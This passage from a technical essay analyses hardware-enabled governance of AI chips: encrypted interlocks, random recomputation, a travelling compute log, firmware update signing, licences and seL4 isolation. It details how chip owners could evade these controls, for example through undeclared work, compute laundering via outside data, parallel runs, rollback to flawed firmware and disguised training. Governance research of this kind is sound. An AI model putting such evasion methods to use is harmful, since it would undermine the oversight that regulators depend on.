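| NVLink | 900 | 6.8 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% |

These results agree with Petrie and Aarne's rounded figures of 0.5%, 3% and 11%. Their printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would give 11%, but the 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes a second. Their count of 50 operations per byte is also rough. AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds, which at four operations a round makes 56 per byte and would raise the NVLink share to 3.8%. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues assumed 60 operations per byte, without the detection of alterations, and also arrived at about 3%.

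The percentages are best treated as a rough guide to the amount of hardware. An H100 reaches its top speed only when multiplying matrices, and its matrix units aren't built for the byte substitutions and bit operations that make up most of AES. Dedicated circuits would run AES instead. They need not delay the data much, because they can prepare AES-GCM's random-looking stream in advance and combine it with the data in one quick step.

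AES-GCM requires every message to have a number that the sender has never used before with the same key. A single repeat can help an attacker infer the secret key. A network card that sends 100 gigabytes a second in 1,000-byte messages uses 100 million numbers a second, so a 32-bit counter would start repeating after 43 seconds. A proof that the numbers never repeat would be short and well worth having.

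Petrie and Aarne suggest that an interlock too slow to authenticate every block could authenticate a random selection. Every block would appear to have a signature, but most signatures would be fake, and the receiver would check only some of the real ones. Suppose one block in 20 has a real signature and the receiver checks half of those. An attacker who alters one block has a 97.5% chance of escaping detection, which falls to about 8% if they alter 100 blocks. The data would no longer be confidential, and the scheme breaks Anderson's second condition by design. Petrie and Aarne accept that it would make the system's security much harder to reason about.

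### Can a checker this fast be small?

Petrie and Aarne's target of keeping up with one of a Blackwell chip's 192 computing units requires trillions of operations a second. They give no total speed for Blackwell, but dividing the slower H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second by 192 gives about 10 trillion. Encrypting 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second takes another 7.5 trillion at 75 operations per byte. A simple one-gigahertz processor core that does one operation per clock tick does a billion a second, so the two jobs together would need more than 17,000 such cores.

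A fast circuit can still be simple enough to verify. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so 100 gigabytes a second is 6.25 billion blocks. At one gigahertz, the device has to complete about six blocks on every tick. Each block takes 14 rounds, so the device needs almost 90 copies of the single-round circuit running at once. The copies can be nearly identical, and a public standard defines exactly what a round does. An engineer could prove that one copy is correct and then prove that the copies are connected properly. Rechecking matrix multiplications is similarly repetitive.

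GCOS was hard to analyse because its instructions did so many different things, and a modern network card is hard to analyse for the same reason. It has to manage congestion, resend lost packets, serve requests from many programs and run a lot of firmware, so verifying the whole card would be much harder than verifying its arithmetic.

A better plan is to divide the device into a small verified core and larger helpers that nobody has to verify completely. The core would hold the keys, apply the rule and control a gate that stays closed unless the core opens it. Whether a helper can stay outside the proof depends on what happens when it fails:

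- The packet-handling logic can sit on the far side of the encryption. It then handles only encrypted data, which it could lose or delay but could not read or convincingly forge. A bug there might stop an honest job, but it would not let a dishonest one through.
- The encryption circuit handles the keys and the unencrypted data, so it belongs in the trusted computing base. The engineers would have to verify it against the standard.
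- The unit that rechecks the accelerator's work can fail in two ways. If it rejects a correct result, it raises a false alarm, but if it accepts a false one, the cheat succeeds. The core could test the unit by occasionally giving it a result with a deliberate error, although this would not reveal a backdoor that responds only to a secret signal.

Petrie and Aarne's ideal interlock is compatible with this division. It directly accesses a simple part of the data path, such as a buffer, and directly controls the encryption hardware, but leaves the rest of the networking logic to others. They also mention an easier version that can read the buffer but does not do the encryption itself. Unless the guarantee processor can stop the traffic some other way, this version can only record it, so it is not a reference monitor.

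Amazon recently did something similar inside Nitro. In slides for a confidential computing conference, AWS (2026) lists the launch of the Nitro Isolation Engine, with formally verified assurance that it keeps virtual machines apart. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one cloud server can run several for different customers.) The slides also cite a 2023 review in which the security firm NCC Group examined Nitro's architecture and affirmed AWS's security claims. The formally verified claim covers only the isolation of virtual machines, not all of Nitro. A flexHEG project could choose a similarly narrow goal, such as proving that no data leaves an accelerator unless the core has opened the gate.

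### Rechecking a sample of the work

Nobody outside the manufacturer can easily verify the accelerator itself, so the guarantee processor needs another way to check the accelerator's results. Petrie and Aarne propose random recomputation for this, in which the guarantee processor repeats part of each declared operation and compares the answers.

If a share *f* of the results is false and the guarantee processor checks *k* results at random, each check has probability 1 − *f* of picking a correct result. The chance of catching at least one false result is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

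| Share of results that are false | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A device that rechecks one result in 192 would have about a 50% chance of catching an owner who falsified 133 results, and a 99% chance of catching one who falsified 882. For ten false results the chance is just over 5%, which was enough for deterrence in the earlier example of a state that would lose twenty times what it hoped to gain.

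The checker may not need to be nearly so fast. Multiplying two matrices of 10,000 rows and columns gives 100 million entries. Each entry takes about 20,000 operations, so the whole product takes 2 × 10¹², but rechecking 100 entries takes only 2 million. An accelerator as fast as an H100 could do about 1,000 of these multiplications a second, so checking 100 entries of each would take 2 billion operations a second rather than 10 trillion. If the accelerator had done some other calculation instead, nearly every entry would be wrong and the first check would probably expose it. Spot checks are weaker for claims that depend on very few numbers, such as a model's score on a safety test, because the owner might need to falsify only one entry in 100 million. The guarantee processor should recompute those numbers in full.

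The owner also must not be able to predict which entries the guarantee processor will check, or the accelerator could compute those correctly and make up the rest. So the guarantee processor has to choose the entries at random, and only after it has a fixed copy of the results. Two correct chips can also produce slightly different results, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance, and an owner may be able to hide small changes within it.

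A more basic limitation is that random recomputation can only test work the developer has declared. Suppose a developer declares 600 operations, runs all of them correctly, and runs 400 more in secret. Every check will pass, however many the guarantee processor makes. This is the most obvious way to cheat a limit on computing work, and catching it requires independent evidence of how busy the accelerator was. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the declarations with power use and timing.

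A cruder method would require almost no trust in the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues noted in 2024 that the secure processor could at least rely on its own clock cycles. Whenever the accelerator has power, the core could deduct operations from the owner's allowance as if the chip were running at top speed. For an H100, this comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations a day. The owner would gain nothing by hiding work, because the core would already have counted it. But this would penalize honest developers, since a job that uses 40% of the chip's top speed would exhaust the allowance two and a half times as fast as it should. The core would need only a clock, a reliable signal that the power is on and a safe upper bound on the chip's speed. If it also controlled the power supply, which the interim report suggests as a way to enforce rules, it could stop a job that never sends anything through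 the network card.

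## A compute limit and an update rule written as formal specifications

Counting clock cycles can limit the work of one chip, but a training run may use thousands of chips that exchange results throughout. Limiting the whole run requires a count that travels with the data. Petrie and Aarne outline a protocol for this and a procedure for approving firmware updates. They describe both informally, but in enough detail for an engineer to write formal specifications and see which properties are missing.

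### A count that travels with the data

In their example, accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000. But if each chip kept a single tally and added every tally it received, B would reach 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The error would grow with each exchange, so two chips that each start at 1,000 and swap results ten times would both show 1,024,000. Keeping the larger of two tallies would prevent this, but then 10,000 chips working in parallel would count as one.

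The protocol therefore uses a log with a separate count for each source, where a source is one accelerator's session between restarts. A's log starts as "A: 2,000". B copies that entry and adds "B: 1,000". When the data returns, A keeps the larger of the two counts listed for A, which are both 2,000, and adds B's entry, for a total of 3,000. Engineers have used nearly the same structure, called a vector clock, in distributed systems since the late 1980s.

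As a state machine, the protocol has five steps.

| Step | What the interlock does |
|---|---|
| Restart | Clears the accelerator's memory, picks a new session name and starts a log with that session at zero |
| Work of size *w* | Adds *w* to the current session's count |
| Send | Attaches a copy of the whole log to the data |
| Receive | Keeps, for each session, the larger of its own count and the incoming one |
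| Load outside data | Adds an entry with the data's size and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data |

To enforce a limit *L*, the interlock allows work or incoming data only if the resulting log would total no more than *L*. It checks incoming data because two results can each be under the limit but exceed it when combined.

The theorem to prove is that the logged total is never below the number of operations that could have influenced the data on the chip. It follows from the more detailed claim that if a chip's log has the count *n* for a session, only the first *n* operations of that session could have influenced the chip's data.

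The proof is by induction over the steps. After a restart the memory is empty, so nothing has influenced it. Work adds the same number to the session's operation count and to its log entry. Sending copies the data and the log together, so the claim holds for the message too. For receiving, suppose the data already on the chip reflects at most the first 2,000 operations of some session, and the new data at most the first 1,500. Those 1,500 are among the 2,000, so the combined data reflects at most the first 2,000, and recording the larger count is enough. The induction fails for outside data unless something else establishes that no hidden computing went into it.

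The theorem treats everything a chip did before sending a message as a possible influence on that message. The device therefore doesn't have to work out which operations mattered, but the log overcounts. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a model took 9 × 10²⁵ to train. If a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second and sharing results, answered users' questions with this model, the log would reach the limit in less than 12 days. The operator would then have to restart the chips and reload the model with its original log, even though answering questions never changed the model.

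Sending also takes time, whereas the state machine treats it as a single step. If the log goes first and the data follows, the accelerator could do more work and add the results to the end of the message. Petrie and Aarne address this by adding an allowance to the count in advance and halting the message if the real count exceeds that total. The interlock also holds back incoming data until the outgoing message is complete. The error from the allowance stays fixed because the receiver keeps the larger of the two counts instead of adding them. But if two chips send each other messages larger than their buffers, holding data back may leave each waiting forever for the other to accept more. The theorem would still be true, since a stuck cluster never exceeds a limit, so the engineers would need a separate proof that messages eventually arrive.

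### How big the log gets

Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for a session's name, 12 for its count and one bit to distinguish accelerators from outside data. A million sessions therefore take about 28 megabytes, which agrees with their rounded figure of 30. The 12-byte count is sensible because an ordinary 8-byte counter would wrap round after about two and a half hours at an H100's top speed, while 12 bytes would last more than a million years.

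Restarts could make the log much longer. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run had restarted all 16,000 accelerators, the final log would have had about 7.5 million entries and exceeded 200 megabytes. The devices could shorten it by replacing all the entries behind a saved snapshot with one total. If a developer later combined two snapshots from the same run, the compute in their shared history would be counted twice, but overstating the total would not let the developer exceed the limit.

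Thirty megabytes is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, but it would far exceed the size of a short message. Sending only the entries that have changed would reduce the overhead, but the proof would then have to cover the case in which an earlier message never arrived and the receiver is missing some entries.

An exported model can carry its log in a signed certificate, which lets another device combine it with other data without double counting. However, the full log also shows how many sessions contributed, which gives a rival a good idea of the cluster's size. A certificate with only an upper bound hides this but makes later counts less exact.

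### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds only under several conditions:

- The local count is never below the work that the accelerator really did.
- Data cannot reach another accelerator by a path that the interlock doesn't log, as it could with an interlock in a network card.
- A restart clears the memory. Petrie and Aarne specify that the power must stay off for long enough, but memory chips retain data for longer when they are cold, so the owner must also be unable to chill them.
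- Sessions never share a name. If two sessions with the same name each did 10²⁰ operations, a chip that merged their logs would keep only one of the counts. With random 16-byte names this won't happen by accident, but an owner who could make the random number generator repeat itself could do it deliberately.
- Nobody can alter a log on its way between devices.
- Outside data contains no hidden results of earlier computing.

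For the first condition, Petrie and Aarne suggest performance counters built into the accelerator, scans of the code it runs, or estimates from its power use. The compute-graph declarations mentioned earlier could give a more exact count. A compute graph lists every operation and data transfer that led to a result. Each declared operation would state the dimensions and number format of its inputs and outputs. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* arithmetic operations, so the count can be calculated from the declaration. Accelerators perform relatively few kinds of operation, so a library of permitted ones could be short, with a proven formula for the amount of arithmetic each requires.

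If the developer declares the whole job in advance, the device can reject one that would exceed the limit. Petrie and Aarne point out that this doesn't suit a sparse mixture of experts, a model that sends each token (a short piece of text) through only some of its parts, because nobody knows the route in advance. But a compute limit may not need the route. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, whichever route the token takes, so the developer could still declare the total compute.

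Even when all these conditions hold, the log omits one kind of influence. If a developer trains ten models with different settings on ten separate clusters and keeps the best one, that model's log contains a tenth of the total work, because the other nine runs sent it no data. Petrie and Aarne mention a similar exception for failed attempts at generating training text. A different check, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, would also cover the discarded runs. The developer accounts for everything the chips did over some period, including idle time, and shows that it adds up to their full capacity.

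### Laundering through outside data

Every training run needs outside data, and that data could hide the results of another run. An owner could train a model up to the limit, copy it to an ordinary disk, and load it into a new session as if it were a text dataset. The new log would start from zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering".

One of their defences is an audit. The device records the hash of whatever it loads, and an auditor who has inspected the same data, perhaps by tracing random samples to their sources, certifies that people produced it. The other defence is a delay, in which the device accepts data only if its hash appeared in a trusted record, such as a public blockchain, a set time earlier. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

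This is slightly too high. Ten runs of 10²⁶ operations make 10²⁷, but there are only nine gaps between ten runs, so the delays add up to 27 months. The computing time is added to that. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 12 days for each run, for a total of about 31 months. With a million accelerators, the total would be a little over 27 months.

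A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the runs happen one after another. An owner with ten clusters could do ten runs at once, publish the hashes, wait three months and load all the results into one new session. The data in that session would have taken 10²⁷ operations to produce, with only a single delay. Petrie and Aarne suggest that even a few seconds of delay between clusters might be enough to obstruct tightly coupled work, but this owner doesn't need tight coupling. Averaging ten finished models is a poor substitute for one large run, but having ten clusters write training text for an eleventh could be more useful. The delay is therefore better at slowing long chains of runs than at limiting the total computing behind a model.

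Petrie and Aarne would also let in small amounts of unexplained data, as long as the device logs how much has accumulated. This works well against smuggled models. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Llama 3 is 810 gigabytes, so smuggling it in at one gigabyte a day would take more than two years. But a limit in bytes does little to limit how much computing went into the data. A gigabyte of plain text contains over 150 million words, which could be solutions that another model used an enormous amount of computing to find.

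### Approving an update

All these rules are in firmware, so anyone who can replace the firmware can remove them. Petrie and Aarne would require at least *k* of *n* authorised parties to sign an update, and they give pseudocode for a short function that checks this. It takes the new firmware, a list of signatures with the signers' names, a table of each authorised signer's public key, and the number *k*. It computes the firmware's hash, skips any name that is unauthorised or already counted, and checks the remaining signatures against the hash. It approves the update once it has valid signatures from *k* signers.

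Assuming the signature-checking code is correct, an engineer could prove by induction over the list that the function approves a file only if at least *k* different authorised names have valid signatures on its hash. This proof would not show that *k* parties approved the update.

The function counts names rather than keys. If the table lists one government's key under two names, that government can sign once, submit the signature twice and get two votes, which is enough on its own when *k* = 2. Requiring every key in the table to be different is easy to specify and prove. But one government might also control two different keys, and no property of the code can rule that out.

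The signers also approve only the hash, so their approval doesn't expire and applies to any device that trusts their keys. If they once signed a test version with the limits switched off, an owner could install it on a production chip. If they signed version 7 before anyone found its flaw, those signatures remain valid after version 8 fixes it. Preventing a return to version 7 requires rollback protection, which isn't part of the function. That protection works only if the version number is inside the signed file, since an owner could otherwise relabel version 7 as version 9. The type of update has to be inside the signed file too, because Petrie and Aarne would require more signatures for a new system than for a change to one setting. The function accepts whatever *k* it receives, so the proof has to cover the code that chooses *k*.

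The proof also has to show that the device installs exactly the bytes it hashed. If the file is in memory that the owner can write to, the owner could submit the approved version and replace it with a different one after the check.

Then there is the choice of *k* itself. These are the consequences for five parties:

| Signatures required | Parties needed to block every update | Signers that any two approved updates share, at minimum |
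|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

If two signatures are enough, two separate pairs of governments could approve conflicting versions with the same number, and the world's devices would split between them. With three or more, at least one government would have to sign both. In general, this overlap requires *k* to be more than half of *n*. But a larger *k* also makes an urgent repair easier to block.

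### When an update changes the signers

An update can also change who may sign the next one. Petrie and colleagues list the implications as an open question in the interim report. The natural property to prove is that every list of signers traces back to the factory's original list through a chain of properly approved changes, but this doesn't guarantee that control stays multilateral. Three of five governments could approve an update that removes the other two, or one that lets a single government sign everything from then on, and the theorem would still hold.

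The specification therefore needs conditions on the new list as well as on the vote. It could require four signatures for any change to the list, forbid the removal of a party without that party's consent, and keep *k* above half of *n*. It could also require each new signer to sign something with its new key first, since a mistyped key might leave nobody able to update the devices. These conditions have to be in code that an ordinary update cannot replace, because otherwise three governments could approve a version that drops them.

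Devices that miss updates cause another problem. Suppose a chip was put in storage with version 3 installed, and the signers have changed twice since then. It cannot check version 9 against the current signers' keys, because it doesn't have them. It has to install the intermediate versions in order, or at least check a signed record of each change of signers. Until it does, it still accepts updates signed by the old signers, so anyone who steals enough of their keys can sign a false version 4 that the chip will accept.

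A firmware update can also reset the operation count. If the new firmware starts with an empty log while the accelerator's memory still holds a half-trained model, the owner gets a new compute allowance for that model. The device must either keep the log through the update or clear the accelerator's memory.

### Licences and the fallback

Owners might decline an update that adds restrictions. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that specify a minimum firmware version and last for a limited time, for example three months. The device would stop if its licence had expired or its firmware was older than the minimum version. An owner can block any message to the device, so letting a licence expire is more reliable than sending an order to stop.

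Once the authorities raise the minimum version, they want every device still running the old firmware to stop within three months. This property holds only if each licence has a fixed expiry date and the device has a clock that the owner cannot set back. If the three months began when the owner loaded the licence, the owner could save licences for later. If the device counted its own clock cycles instead of tracking the date, the owner could leave it idle and use the remaining time years afterwards. Petrie and Aarne mention the second problem and suggest requiring usage reports.

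An unlicensed device falls back on the baseline ruleset instead of stopping, which limits the power of whoever issues the licences. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues describe this ruleset as a permanently approved version of the firmware. Permanent approval conflicts with rollback protection, which refuses old versions, so the specification needs an exception. An owner who knows of a flaw in the baseline version can then switch the device to that version at any time by letting the licence lapse.

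Petrie and colleagues point out that if the fallback allows unrestricted use of small clusters, it also has to limit their bandwidth to the outside. The specification needs numbers for both the cluster size and the bandwidth. At one megabyte a second, a cluster could send out a model the size of Llama 3 in just over nine days, so many small clusters could still combine their work every week or two. Petrie and colleagues also suggest permanently allowing particular workloads, such as running one model with specified safeguards, but nobody could withdraw that permission if the model later turned out to be dangerous.

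### What the count is supposed to mean

If engineers prove all of this and the assumptions hold, the count of operations will be reliable, but it will only approximate what a treaty or law is meant to regulate.

Laws differ in which operations they count. The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which are numbers stored with a movable decimal or binary point. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A training run in 8-bit integer arithmetic would therefore count fully in California, but hardly at all in the EU if regulators read the definition literally. The word "assignment" could also raise the EU count by half or more, because each pair of one multiplication and one addition in a matrix product usually comes with at least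 one stored result. An engineer writing the specification has to choose which definition to use in the formulas that count operations.

It is also unclear which operations belong to a model. The EU Act's recitals include the generation of synthetic data, and California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The travelling log handles both fairly well as long as the data stays on flexHEG devices. It does worse with systems made of separate parts. For example, a developer could train several expert models, each under the limit, and route each question to the right one. The devices might pass one model's answer to another as though a user had typed it. Petrie and colleagues, who describe this problem, suggest requiring an authenticated connection to each human user, or having regulators look for suspicious groups of similar training runs.

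A limit that applies only to training also needs a way to recognise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) makes this point about a proposed treaty that would restrict training but allow inference, the use of a finished model. One possible sign of training is the precision of the arithmetic, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this unreliable because developers have trained large models at low precision. That paper suggests watching for repeated changes to a model's parameters in memory, which is closer to the definition of training.

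Classifiers trained on measurements perform well on undisguised workloads. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded the electrical activity of GPUs running 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Its classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The step that updates the parameters made training especially recognisable. The study also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference, but these were not intended as a comprehensive test against a determined owner.

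Other workloads can also be disguised as training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five simulated workloads that had the power pattern of training but trained nothing, including a program that only alternated between computing and communicating. Three detection rules classified all five as training at least 97% of the time. Two of the rules recognised a real training job only 59% and 47% of the time when it was asynchronous, meaning that its chips didn't work in step. A decoy could also perform the parameter update and discard the result, which would probably fool the first study's classifier too.

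A classifier trained to catch disguised workloads can also flag honest ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a published classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained on both disguised and honest workloads. The classifier caught all three test runs that hid training alongside other work, but it also flagged every recording of honest prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt. The study's own method compares the chip's electrical signature with recordings of the specific work the operator declared. Checking a compute graph is similar, since it also tests a specific claim instead of trying to recognise training in general. But knowing exactly which operations ran doesn't establish whether a rule prohibits them.

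A ban on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, shows the difficulty. Petrie and Aarne list it among the things that a device might eventually check automatically. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and a program marks two of them correct. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model's parameters move in the direction

*r*₁∇log *p*₁ + *r*₂∇log *p*₂ + … + *r*₈∇log *p*₈,

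where *r* is the reward for an answer, *p* is the probability that the model gives it, and ∇log *p* is the change in the parameters that most quickly makes the answer more likely. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, six of the terms vanish. What remains is the same update that the model would get from ordinary training on a file containing the two correct answers. A device that examined only the update could not tell them apart.

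The rule could instead depend on the file's origin and prohibit training on text that a model wrote and a program selected. That would also prohibit much ordinary data cleaning, because developers use programs to filter web pages, many of which are now written by models. An owner could also evade the rule by saving the two correct answers outside the system for three months and then bringing them back in as old text.

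## seL4 as the operating system kernel of a guarantee processor

Because rules like these are hard to define, governments would probably have to revise them often. In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such a device must do, Dalrymple (2025) suggested accepting new policies as often as every ten minutes. Each revision would put new code on the processor that also holds the signing key and decides which updates to accept. An operating system kernel could isolate the new code from the key and from the code that decides which updates to accept. The best-documented candidate is seL4, which in 2009 became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification.

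### What a rule program should not be able to reach

A bug in a rule program that reads a developer's compute-graph declaration might let an overlong declaration overwrite adjacent memory. Without isolation, the developer could use the bug to read the signing key and certify anything. Isolation would limit the developer to controlling that one rule program, which could still wrongly approve a job but could not forge certificates, replace the firmware or switch off the other rules.

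Isolation also protects the developer from the people who write the rules. Dalrymple wants owners to be able to trust that no future firmware will leak or alter their data, while the governing authority controls only whether a computation may run. A rule program therefore has to be able to read the developer's work and stop it, but must not send it anywhere. The kernel can enforce this by letting the program output only its verdict. A malicious rule program could still leak data through its verdicts. With one yes-or-no answer every ten minutes, it could pass 144 bits a day to anyone who saw the answers, enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. Dalrymple would also like the device to work with no outgoing data connection, which would close this channel.

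A kernel is hard to avoid when a guarantee processor has to run several rule programs side by side, such as one that counts operations throughout a job and one that monitors which devices exchange data. A device that only ran the counter described earlier could do without a kernel, because engineers could prove the whole program correct and there would be no other program to protect it from. Engineers could also avoid a kernel by putting the key, the counter and the gate on one small processor and the rule programs on another, with only short messages of a fixed format between them. If the second processor ran one rule program at a time and cleared its memory in between, the rule programs would not need protection from each other either.

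### A kernel that nobody has proposed

No AI chip governance proposal appears to name seL4, or any other verified kernel, as the operating system of a guarantee processor. Dalrymple comes closest. In his talk he argued that HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017, had shown that software with no exploitable bugs is possible. He gave adding Nvidia drivers to seL4 and verifying them as an example of the work still to do, but he was discussing computer security in general and had not yet turned to flexHEG. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes formally verified protocols between the separate parts of a data centre, but its purpose is to protect AI models from hostile states, not to check the data centre's owner.

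seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the jobs that need full control of the processor and leaves drivers, networking and files to ordinary programs. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, it has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. By the rule of thumb he cites, of one to three bugs per thousand lines, an unverified kernel of 10,000 lines would still have 10 to 30 bugs, and one might be enough to expose the key.

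To use a piece of memory or a communication channel, a program on seL4 must hold a capability for it, a token that the kernel keeps and no program can forge. On a guarantee processor, only the signing program would hold a capability for the memory that contains the key. A rule program would have one capability to read the log and another to send its verdict to the program that controls the gate. *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (microkerneldude, 2021) explains that the kernel will not let a program write to memory without the right capability, and will not write to that memory on the program's behalf.

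A new rule program might also contain an endless loop. If the loop took all the processor's time, the device could not run the program that installs a corrected version. seL4's newer MCS configuration lets the designer limit each program's share of processor time. Heiser gives the example of a network driver allowed to run for 2 microseconds in every 10.

### From the specification to the binary

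The proofs start from an abstract specification of what the kernel does in response to each request. The functional correctness proof shows that the C code does only what this specification allows, which rules out crashes and buffer overflows within the kernel. Code that correctly implements an insecure specification is still insecure, so the seL4 team also proved that the specification enforces integrity (no unauthorised writing) and confidentiality (no unauthorised reading). Because the code follows the specification, these results also hold for the code.

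The processor runs a binary compiled from the C code, and a compiler can introduce mistakes. For some processors, an automatic tool proves that the binary does the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

How far this chain extends depends on the processor. The coverage below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, its more recent announcements in *seL4 News*, and *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel.

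| Processor and configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except an optimised route for common messages | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time limits (MCS) | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not announced | Not announced |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the same optimised route | No | No |

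None of these configurations meets every need of a guarantee processor. The one that can stop an endless loop has no proof of confidentiality yet. The older RISC-V configuration has the full chain but leaves out floating-point hardware, which a rule program would need to recheck an accelerator's arithmetic quickly. The 64-bit Arm configuration includes floating-point hardware. Barry (2026), who worked on the security proofs for 64-bit Arm, notes that floating-point data may remain in physical registers after the processor switches to another program, so the team needed new proof techniques.

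The proofs also apply only to particular boards and a single processor core, although work on several cores is under way. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists 29 platforms that run seL4. Only one of the five RISC-V platforms among them had a verified configuration in 2024. A guarantee processor would be a new platform, and it would need hardware page tables, which seL4 uses to separate programs. The small cores in OpenTitan and Caliptra, the two designs that Petrie and colleagues recommend extending, have a simpler form of memory protection, so seL4 would not run on them without major changes.

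### What the proof cost

The original proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. It needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The seL4 proofs have since grown to well over a million lines in total.

Eleven person-years is slightly more than the low end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 to 40 person-years for designing a new guarantee processor. A flexHEG project would not have to repeat those eleven person-years of work, because the kernel and its proofs are open source, but it would have to adapt the proofs to a new chip and verify its own programs.

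Verifying those programs could easily take more effort than verifying the kernel did. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a program with a specification twice as large as seL4's would take about 44 person-years to verify. This is another argument for isolation, because if engineers could divide the specification into five equal parts and verify each separately, the total effort would fall to a fifth. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, since the parts also need specifications for how they interact, but the reduction could still be large if the kernel prevents the parts from interfering with each other in any other way.

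### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold. Several of these conditions might not be met on a guarantee processor.

| The proofs assume that | On a guarantee processor |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | Engineers would need to review or verify the version for the new chip |
| The hardware works as modelled and nobody tampers with it | The owner may tamper with it, for example by fault injection |
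| The code that manages caches and address translation is correct | A mistake could crash the kernel in the middle of a job |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel correctly | The owner can restart the device at will and attack it during start-up |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | The guarantee processor should read the accelerator's memory in this way |
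| For confidentiality, the model includes every channel that could leak information | The model leaves out timing |

The assumption about caches proved false in July 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a bug that let a program crash the whole system by asking the kernel to clean the cache for memory no longer in use. The bug was in every earlier version, including verified configurations for 32-bit Arm, where the proofs missed it because they assume cache maintenance is correct. Only a program with an unusual set of capabilities could trigger the bug, and the standard tools for building seL4 systems do not grant that set.

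On a guarantee processor, a crash like this would be harmless if the gate closed whenever the kernel stopped. If the gate stayed open, an owner could get a job approved, crash the kernel and carry on without checks. A simple timer circuit could prevent this by closing the gate unless the kernel reset the timer every few milliseconds.

The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported a number of the problems fixed in that release. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified kernel code. This is the project's own count, though anyone can inspect the code. The count supports Dalrymple's optimism about proof but not quite his claim about software with no exploitable bugs, since every real system also contains unverified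 code.

### Direct memory access

The most awkward assumption concerns direct memory access (DMA). Normally the processor checks every program's use of memory against the page tables that seL4 controls, but a DMA engine copies data without these checks. If a guarantee processor set the engine to copy part of the accelerator's memory to the wrong address, the copy could overwrite the kernel with data the owner had chosen.

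The seL4 Foundation says engineers must also verify the driver for any such device. Many chips have an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach. seL4 can use one, but none of the verified configurations take it into account. NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where seL4 began, presented the first proof of confidentiality, which required DMA to be off. The proof also ruled out changes to the communication channels between partitions. This restriction would be inconvenient for a device that keeps receiving new rule programs.

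A purpose-built chip could avoid much of this difficulty. Its designers could connect the DMA engine to a separate buffer that contains only copied data. If the buffer starts at address *B* and has size *S*, a small circuit would allow a transfer of length *n* to address *a* only if *a* ≥ *B*, *n* ≤ *S* and *a* − *B* ≤ *S* − *n*. In the more obvious test, *a* + *n* ≤ *B* + *S*, the sums could wrap round like the 8-bit counter. Engineers could prove this circuit correct, and the assumption about DMA would then follow from the design of the chip. Writes from the host processor and the accelerator would need the same kind of restriction.

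This would be much harder on a processor inside an existing accelerator. In *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, Meier, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that seL4's hardware assumptions do not match modern chips, which contain many small processors running their manufacturers' own firmware. If any of these processors can write to the kernel's memory, the kernel's correctness depends on it. They propose formally describing which processors can access which memory, using the manufacturer's documentation and assuming the worst where it is unclear. Running seL4 on one of the small management cores in an Nvidia GPU would require such a description for all the others.

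### Leaks through timing

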